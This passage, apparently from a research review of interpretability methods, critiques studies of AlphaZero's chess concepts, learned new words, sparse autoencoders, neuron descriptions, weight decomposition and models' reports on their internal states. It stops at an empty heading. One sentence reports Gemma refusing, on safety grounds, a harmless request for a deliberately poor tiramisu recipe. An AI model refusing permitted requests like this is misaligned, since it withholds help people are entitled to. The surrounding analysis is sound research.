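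The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The grandmasters may have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange-looking answers, and so looked harder for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level always look for them. That is plausible, but one grandmaster initially solved none of 12 puzzles, and could have improved a lot from a hint about what kind of answer to expect.

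Some of the network students trained on random positions as a control. The experiment with people had no control, but it could have had one with little extra work, because each grandmaster studied different concepts. Testing each grandmaster before and after on concepts that only the others had studied would have shown how much of the gain was general. The experiment is decent evidence that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves better from a few dozen examples, but much weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts.

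### The case for new words

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, argues in a position paper that people will need new words for what machines have learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept, so using an old word hides the difference. When researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, the name encouraged people to assume that it tracked what they meant by sentiment. A new word would remind them that whether it did was still an open question, and would be short enough to reuse and combine with other words.

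Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any unfamiliar concept with existing words, but argue that the descriptions would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it is too weak to support the "can't" in their title. They also accept that having a name for a concept is different from understanding it.

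Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding. The training examples pair prompts containing the new word with the kind of answer it should produce. Most of their words taught the model a human concept, but one was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. They had Gemma, a small language model from Google, score its own answers, and trained a word for "good" on the highest and lowest scorers. When asked for an extremely "not good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so researchers could learn something about the model's standards from the word. The effect was small, though, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

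Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They also asked the model what each new word meant, then replaced the word with the resulting description to see if it had the same effect. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed, in percent:

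| Concept | New word | Description in ordinary words | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, ordinary words did nearly as well as the new ones. But people had thought of all seven concepts beforehand, so this result doesn't refute the case for new words. A better test used a new word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, gives a higher probability, a property nobody can easily describe. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead.

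Some of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. For example, it gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "single-sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. However, "lack" is fairly close in meaning to brevity, and the comparison was with prompts that made no such request. Trying many unrelated nouns in the same phrase would show how unusual "lack" is. At least one other suggested synonym, "record", had no effect on length, so the phrase does not shorten responses with every word.

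Later work has mostly used new words to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words changed behaviour more effectively than a common fine-tuning method with the same data and settings. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) aims to use new words to add skills without changing a model's weights. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a new word stands for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, and the developers remove the word before deployment. All these uses start with something people want to convey to the model. Few researchers have tried to find words for things people don't yet understand, such as AlphaZero's concepts.

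### Whether capable networks converge

If capable networks had the same concepts as people, new words would matter less. The platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, because they all model the same world and few representations work well for many tasks at once. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss the related view that larger models will gradually close the gap with human understanding. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen as machines overtake them.

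Both views could be true, since networks could converge with one another on concepts that people do not have. The word "lack" may be an example, because it made two models answer briefly although people would not read it as a request for brevity. But both models come from Google and may share training data, so their agreement is weak evidence for convergence in general.

The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero learned roughly the standard piece values without any human games, and a second training run acquired human concepts in much the same pattern as the first, as we would expect if the game itself favours certain concepts. But threats became harder to decode as AlphaZero got stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, whose early layers encoded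 human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and deeper layers with 50–65%.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero also led to different opening moves. In one well-known position, two runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, while two others gave a different reply 89–93%. McGrath and colleagues see this as evidence that there are several ways to master chess. But many experts consider the two replies equally good, so networks with identical concepts could still favor different ones.

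Researchers could test more directly whether networks converge on the same concepts by starting with the concept vectors that passed Schut and colleagues' filters. They would train other strong chess networks from scratch, with different designs, and fit a linear map from AlphaZero's activations to theirs on ordinary positions. If the networks share a concept, its mapped vector should separate good lines from bad ones in new positions, and changing a network's activations along that vector should change the moves it chooses. Researchers would also need to run these tests with random vectors as a control.

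Testing whether models converge on human concepts requires a different experiment. Researchers could take concepts from a series of increasingly capable models and teach each concept to one group of people with a new word and examples, and to another with the best available description in ordinary words. Both groups would then predict what the model does in new cases. As the models improve, the descriptions should work better if models are converging on human concepts, but fall further behind the new words if Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right.

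## Dictionary features, neurons or weights as the parts of a network

Researchers looking for AlphaZero's concepts assumed that a concept is a direction in one layer's activations. When such a direction has no clear meaning, the network may have packed unrelated things together so tightly that no choice of parts would be readable, or the researchers may have divided it into the wrong parts. These two cases are easy to confuse. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a set of research notes, lists ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition, for example because the features lie at an angle to the neurons or have a nonlinear code. Choosing better parts would remove the confusion in such cases.

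Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for a network's parts among the directions in a learned dictionary. Others have recently gone back to individual neurons, and a team at the company Goodfire splits up the weights.

### What dictionaries recover

Dictionaries are meant to separate concepts that share neurons. Some of the best evidence that they can comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose early layers contain neurons that detect curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional detectors that fill gaps between the known ones, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This is a better test than labelling whatever features an SAE produces, because researchers knew from the existing detectors roughly what the missing ones should look like.

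SAEs have also partly recovered from a bad result in steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature. In the 2025 study that introduced AxBench, a steering benchmark, even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result relied on badly labelled features. They used each latent in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 as a probe, checking which tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", it predicted. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs that also passed a test of influence on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each pair.

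On AxBench, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. The selected features beat the simple steering baselines and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

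These 50 pairs are the best of many thousands of latents, so the result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering features, but not that a typical latent is one. The labelling also requires tagged text, which nobody has for states without a human name.

### Leftover error, splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation h as ĥ, leaving an error e = h − ĥ. If the SAE explains 90% of the variance, the other 10% is error, so the error's typical length is √0.1, or about 32%, of the activation's typical distance from the average activation. A module that reads a single direction could depend mostly on this error. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore add the error back after editing a latent, so that they don't test the SAE's mistakes together with the feature.

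The features depend on the dictionary's size and on the sparsity penalty. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow latent represents part of what a broader one would otherwise represent. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), so a dog gives the state (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs the state using both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along (1, 1) reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the single latent, which leaves the "animal" latent inactive on dogs. A researcher who removed the "animal" latent to test whether a router depends on animals would find no effect on dogs, even if the router always uses the animal direction.

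Average scores can hide such problems. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines how much of the total activation each latent accounts for in hundreds of SAEs. The ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, account for a median of 7.8% of an input's activation, and for over 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest shares tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant, with nearly identical directions. A dictionary can therefore get a good average score from thousands of rarely used latents while the ones that matter on most inputs remain hard to interpret. Making the SAE sparser doesn't solve this. In GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs concentrated more of the activation in a few latents in 17 of the 18 combinations of width and design.

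### A circle of weekdays

Curved features show how a dictionary can have accurate labels and still miss how the network works. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78).

An SAE's latents can't have negative strengths, but four latents pointing right, up, left and down could rebuild every day exactly. Tuesday would be 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up". None of these latents stands for a day, and their total strength averages 1.27 per day. Seven latents, one for each day, are also exact but have a total strength of only 1 for each day, so the sparsity penalty favours them. A researcher would readily label these seven Monday to Sunday.

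The labels are correct, but a list of active latents no longer shows that the days form a cycle, because their order is recorded only in the angles between the dictionary's columns. If the network finds the day three days later by rotating the circle three steps, the dictionary splits that single operation into seven separate facts.

SAEs can capture a curve in two ways, according to a 2026 study cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). A group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, or each latent can cover one stretch of the curve. Covering a continuous quantity in stretches reduces accuracy. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle and only one is active at a time, a point halfway between two of them has an error of sin 22.5°, or 38% of its length.

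Quantities like this occur in language models. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series of interpretability research, covers the geometry of a counting task. A halting gate may well read such a quantity too, since a computation's progress is a matter of degree. If so, its latents would look like many narrow, unrelated detectors until someone examined the angles between them.

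### Active sets that change when the request stays the same

People who use SAEs often treat the active latents as a bag of concepts, where adding a concept to the input adds latents without removing any. On this view, describing a shovel as yellow would add latents for yellow and keep those for shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that wide enough SAEs do behave this way on artificial data with known features. They then built 200 sequences of prompts for language models, each placing up to five adjectives before a noun, and compared the latents active at the noun. Some latents that were active for the plain noun switched off when the description became more specific.

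Some of these losses are harmless. A latent for "noun directly after an article" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. Absorption would also switch latents off, because "yellow shovel" might have a latent of its own. Losses are unavoidable in some designs, such as a TopK SAE, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, so a latent for "yellow" can switch on only if another switches off.

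Bolik and colleagues also checked whether overlap between active sets matches people's judgments of typicality, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most categories, the correlation was close to zero. But the overlap did follow the similarities between the model's own activations, so at least part of the mismatch is between the model and people, and a better dictionary wouldn't remove that part.

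Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 27 SAEs on eight language models. They kept a request essentially the same but added irrelevant context, changed its format, or made small edits to its words or punctuation. In every SAE, context and format produced larger recurring changes than the small edits. On new variants, the features they had selected moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets of the same size from the same pool.

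A model has to represent the format as well as the request, so a changed active set isn't necessarily an error, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the active set as a summary of the request. Mei and Ma also found that features with large, recurring changes raised or lowered a safety classifier's score much more than other features with similar classifier weights did. But they had trained this classifier on the SAE's features, so the finding doesn't show that the language model's later layers use those changes.

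### From a label to an effect

Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. In all three kinds of SAE they tested, a feature's removal rarely changed the scores in a similar direction across contexts. The changes would have been similar if the feature worked as a fixed steering direction.

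Features tied to stable facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in operations such as copying had effects scattered across the vocabulary. We would expect this of a copying feature, because it promotes one word in one prompt and a different word in the next. It may perform the same operation each time even though no list of words describes it. Allocation signals probably resemble copying features, because "use this expert" and "run another loop" favour different words on every input. A study of an allocation module should therefore measure a feature's effect on the module's decision before looking at the words it promotes.

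Descriptions can also fail to identify which feature has an effect. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steers the model on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seem to concern blue, judging from the words they promote. The researchers picked these groups by hand, so the groups don't show how common the problem is.

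A more basic worry is that these methods can find structure where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to cases where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected social emotions in a dead fish. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an SAE whose encoder and decoder were kept at random values did about as well as a trained SAE at causal editing and at probing with a few features. A readable label or a successful edit is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to a randomized network or SAE.

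### The last layer of InceptionV1

The belief that neurons are too tangled to study also goes back to InceptionV1. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean the network had stored the car among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Hardly any neurons in the last layer were interpretable.

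Cammarata, now at Goodfire, rejects this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so that combination was not a hidden car feature. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also concludes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

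According to Cammarata, problems in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools made the last layer's result look worse than it was. Designers later changed architectures to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained the model with such changes, using the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Comparing models of different sizes tests the superposition account more directly. If a network combines unrelated features in one neuron when it runs out of neurons, shrinking it should produce more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones instead had neurons for broader categories. For example, one neuron in a small model covered many kinds of car, while a larger model had neurons for specific cars.

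This is good evidence that a network of this kind can have a readable last layer, but weaker evidence about why the original was unreadable, because the architectural changes could have worked by reducing superposition. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons during training. The deep layers were messy again, and the neurons seemed to expand from one subject into neighbouring ones, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

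People can find a link between almost any two things in hindsight, so the claim that a neuron responds to related subjects needs a test that could fail. Researchers could test the cat and car neuron on V shapes that belong to neither, and on cats and cars with the V removed. To test the wider claim, they could train several copies of the network from different random starting weights. Related subjects should keep ending up together if Cammarata is right, but the mixtures should differ between copies if neurons mix things arbitrarily. SAEs also found extra curve detectors in the original network, so a list of its neurons can leave out features even in the early layers, where neurons are easiest to interpret.

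### Neurons in language models

Earlier results for language models were discouraging. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project that year could explain about 1.7% of neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimates are that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

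A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(p·h) × (q·h)

where p and q are learned directions and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. If p·h is 2 and q·h is 3, then a is 5.3 and the neuron adds w to the stream 5.3 times over. If q·h is −3, it subtracts the same amount, which can serve a different purpose. A rater who considers both signs together may see a mixture where each pole has a single job.

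It also matters whether raters consider what activates a neuron or what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

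In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict when those neurons fire. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. A harder test would replace the random text with passages on the same subject in which the neuron doesn't fire.

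Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more demanding. They removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions named the wrong properties. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

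In a second set of experiments, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) used neurons for practical tasks. They chose the neurons by looking at the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors promote according to the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

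These tests start from a known target, such as harmful text, and show that at least one of a model's many neurons is useful. An experiment by Shone and Dunlap is more relevant to unnamed states. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without a list of concepts to look for. Researchers could compare a router or a halting gate before and after a stage of training in the same way.

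### How many neurons, and on which tokens

Some researchers think these results have raised expectations too high. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's estimate could be right even if 90% of neurons have one main function, because knowing what each neuron does is only a first step toward knowing how they produce an answer together.

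The number of neurons involved makes this difficulty concrete. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same limit:

| Dense model family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
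|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grows much faster than that share falls. Nobody can read a list of 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if each neuron is clear. This is a strong objection to the idea that clean neurons make a model easy to understand, but it is not evidence that the neurons are unclean, despite the post's title. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

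Neurons inside experts look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to them. inneratom-ai also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method of grouping similar vectors, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

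In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to predict what models will do in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in those situations. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could also matter more on unusual inputs, since a 2.9% average rise in loss can include a large rise on a few tokens.

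### Splitting the weights

Dictionaries and neuron descriptions both concern the states that a network passes through. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that the weights do the computing, so the parts should be pieces of the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

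Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation h along one direction v and writes along one direction u, so its output is u(v·h). Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, but also of a piece for their average and a piece for their difference. If only one of the numbers is ever nonzero at a time, the first version needs one piece per input and the second needs two. The method looks for a sum in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

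A separate small network estimates the causal importance g of every piece at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies each piece by a mask m, which may take any value from g to 1, and runs the model with the altered weights. Training minimises a combination of five terms:

- the change in the model's word predictions under random masks;
- the change under masks chosen to do the most damage;
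- the total importance, so that few pieces count as necessary on any input;
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important often;
- the size of Δ.

The penalty on frequent use prevents unrelated pieces from merging. Suppose two pieces write along the same u but read different directions, v₁ and v₂, each on a separate 5% of tokens. Their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, could also be a single piece, needed on 10% of tokens. Total importance is the same either way, so the method penalises frequency slightly more than proportionally. If the penalty were frequency to the power 1.5, it would be 0.032 for the merged piece and 0.022 in total for the two separate pieces.

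### The adversarial step

A piece counts as unnecessary only if the model can do without it in any combination with other unnecessary pieces. Removing all of them at once is a much weaker test. For example, if 50 supposedly unnecessary pieces each change an output by +0.1 and another 50 each change it by −0.1, their effects cancel, so removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged. Scaling each piece by a random mask between 0 and 1 typically shifts the output by only about 0.3, but removing just the 50 negative pieces shifts it by 5.

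Braun and colleagues find such combinations by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the masks in the direction that increases the damage. The decomposition must then count those pieces as important or find better ones. An earlier version of the method used only random masks and could have missed these combinations. The adversarial step tests a decomposition of weights much as a well-chosen new dataset tests a probe, by searching for conditions under which the explanation fails.

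Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. The pieces were also about as interpretable as transcoders, and splitting was less common. In attention layers, some pieces with a clear function spanned several attention heads, so treating each head as a unit would have broken them up. Braun and colleagues also used the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons, and the change worked as intended.

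An edit planned from the parts and then confirmed in the model is strong evidence that those parts are real. But this evidence concerns one behaviour in a very small model; Qwen3-32B has nearly 500 times as many weights.

### The same questions for all three

Each of the three approaches leaves something different unexplained. A dictionary leaves a reconstruction error and does not describe how one state becomes the next. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model, but an account limited to the most active neurons omits many weak activations. Attention layers also have no neurons. A weight decomposition covers attention layers, but it leaves Δ and some error under the worst masks. It also relies on the network that estimates importance, whose workings nobody has explained.

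Neurons have a clear advantage when researchers repeat an analysis. Two teams that study the same trained model start from identical neurons, even if they label them differently. The parts in a dictionary depend on how someone trained it. Hoang and colleagues give the number of features that selection procedures picked for the same tasks in three kinds of SAE, all with about 65,000 latents and trained on the same layer:

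| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a city's country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Completing a made-up rule | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The procedure for countries differed from that for the other tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In one dictionary, a fifth of all latents seem to be involved in naming countries, and in another, about 4%. These dictionaries are different designs rather than two runs of one design, but they show how much the parts can depend on the analyst. Weight decomposition also starts training from random values, so a useful check would be to run it twice, match the pieces by the directions they read and write, and see whether removing matched pieces has the same effect in both runs.

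The approaches have passed different intervention tests. Selected SAE features and selected neurons can both steer a model, though the effects of SAE features often vary with context. Descriptions of neurons predict their strong activations well enough to repair most of the damage from removing them. Only weight decomposition includes the effects of removing parts in combination in its training objective. This makes it more likely to find parts that predict the effects of untried interventions, though this has not yet been shown on a large model.

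### What each would make of a router or a gate

With a dictionary, we can split expert i's logit, rᵢ·h, into contributions from the latents, a constant and the error's contribution, rᵢ·e. RouterInterp uses the latents' contributions to find the ones that predict routing. The error's contribution is easy to compute and shows how far to trust an explanation based on the latents. Suppose the latents and the constant push a halting gate's input up by 0.4, towards stopping, and the error pushes it down by 0.7. The gate continues, so the explanation gets its decision wrong. How often dropping the error changes the decision is a better measure of a dictionary for this purpose than the overall variance it explains.

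If the parts are neurons, the logit is a sum over everything that earlier parts of the network wrote to the stream. If we hold the normalisation before the router fixed, a neuron with activation a and output vector w contributes a(rᵢ·w). The sum has no error term, but it can have hundreds of thousands of neuron terms, plus terms from attention and the embedding. For a halting gate in a looped model, the same neurons recur in every loop, so researchers could plot a neuron's contribution loop by loop and see whether it follows the model's confidence, the number of loops already run, or something else.

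Weight decomposition can be applied to the router's matrix. In the earlier example, one expert's row is the sum of a direction for injuries and a direction for electronic components. The two directions matter on different tokens, so the penalty on frequent use should split the row into a piece that responds to injuries and a piece that responds to electronics. A piece could also raise the logits of several experts at once, which would reveal groups of experts that describing each one separately would miss.

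A linear gate has only one row, so every way of splitting it gives pieces that are as simple as possible, and the choice of split depends entirely on which pieces are needed for which inputs. The objective would also need to change, because Braun and colleagues measure damage to word predictions, and a piece of a gate could alter many exits without changing the next word. Measuring the change in exit probabilities instead would prevent the method from discarding such a piece.

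The Sokoban network would be a good test case for comparing the three approaches because researchers already know much of its mechanism. Its channels, which serve as its neurons, were largely interpretable, and SAEs added little. Its plan-extension kernels are weights, so a weight decomposition should recover them on its own. Removing the component that extends paths to the right should then stop those paths from growing without affecting paths in other directions.

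## What a language model can report about its own internal states

After splitting a network into dictionary features, neurons or pieces of weights, people still have to work out what each part means. Because a language model produces words, researchers have also tried to get the labels from the model itself. This can work only if the model's output depends on the state being described. For allocation modules, the model would also have to be able to describe the states that control its computation.

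### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their own brain activity and learns to raise or lower it, for example to become less afraid of spiders. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They picked a direction in the residual stream at one layer and ran the model on first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, measured how far the average lay along that direction, and labelled the sentence 1 if the value was high and 0 if it was low. Each prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences but no explanation of the labels.

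The model then did one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** it predicted the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** it wrote a new sentence to match a given label.
- **Implicit control:** it received a label to imitate and a randomly chosen sentence, so it could not change its activations by choosing different words.

For the control tasks, the researchers compared the average activation along the direction when the model imitated label 1 with the average when it imitated label 0. They divided the difference by the standard deviation, so averages of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 would give an effect of 2.

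One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these components have no clear meaning.

The model reported the moral direction best, reaching its top accuracy after relatively few examples. It did next best on the first few principal components and worst on late ones such as the 512th. The directions that were easier to report were generally easier to control too. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control and close to zero in early layers. Both kinds of control tended to be stronger in larger models and deeper layers. When Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their usual range.

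Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report span a space with far fewer dimensions than the activation space. This is plausible, but they extrapolated from a few directions and did not measure the number of dimensions. An ideal observer with access to the activations predicted the labels much better than the model did, so the activations contained enough information for the model to do better. The model may have needed more than 256 examples to learn to report directions along which its activations barely vary. Training the model's weights on the same task would show whether the reportable space can grow.

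It is also unclear how far the task tests self-knowledge. A person could learn to predict labels based on the moral direction just by reading the sentences, and Li, Xiong and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. Giving the same labelled sentences to a different model would be a useful control. If that model predicted the labels equally well, the first model would not need special access to its own activations to succeed. Labels based on late components would test such access better, because they mean little to an outside reader.

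The method works with any direction, including one that an allocation module reads. For a looped model such as Ouro, researchers could label sentences by the halting gate's output and test whether the model learns to predict the labels.

### Probes for effort, risk and other states

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for control signals with linear probes. They propose that language models represent six properties of their own situation that affect how they reason. For each property, they wrote two contrasting instructions and put each one before the same 200 questions. A probe at each layer read the activation at the prompt's last token and predicted which instruction the prompt contained. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-30B, where 0.5 is chance:

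| Property | Contrasting instructions | First layer | Best layer | Questions from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational effort | Answer at once, or show all reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will get a score, or a friend is asking | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences, or nothing is at stake | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
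| Self-assessed capability | You are an expert, or you often make mistakes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise answer, or explore freely | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a researcher, or to a small child | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe's perfect accuracy after one layer probably reflects the wording of the prompts. One layer can barely estimate how much effort a question needs, but its attention heads can copy information about a word like "immediately" to the last position. The same fixed instructions appear in the training and test prompts, so a probe can succeed just by detecting them.

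Because the researchers reused the instructions with the new questions, the last column rules out probes that work only on the original questions, but not probes that detect the wording of the instructions. Even so, the three properties that were easiest to decode in the first layer transferred worst, and the probe for risk fell to chance. Li, Bai and colleagues also note that probes from very early layers generalise poorly, and suggest that those layers encode surface features of the task.

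In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, the probes averaged only 0.63 even at their best layers, although the prompts contained the same kinds of instruction. This result fits less well with an explanation based on wording, but larger models may simply carry more of the wording to the last token. Results for the largest model, with 235 billion weights, add little evidence because its accuracies by layer are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set of about seven prompts.

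The researchers also added each probe's direction to the activations during generation. The positive direction for effort means "answer at once". In the 30-billion-parameter model, responses averaged 680 words when this direction was subtracted and 491 when it was added. Accuracy was 81% and 88% respectively, a difference of one correct answer out of 16 questions. In two of the five models, adding the direction lowered the conciseness score instead of raising it. The direction for audience expertise had almost no effect in the 30-billion-parameter model, even though the probe could decode that property nearly perfectly.

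A better test of an effort signal would leave out instructions about effort. Researchers could check whether the probe's reading on plain questions predicts how long the model then reasons, even among questions of similar length and topic. They could also test the existing probes on paraphrases of the training instructions that share none of their key words.

### The Jacobian lens

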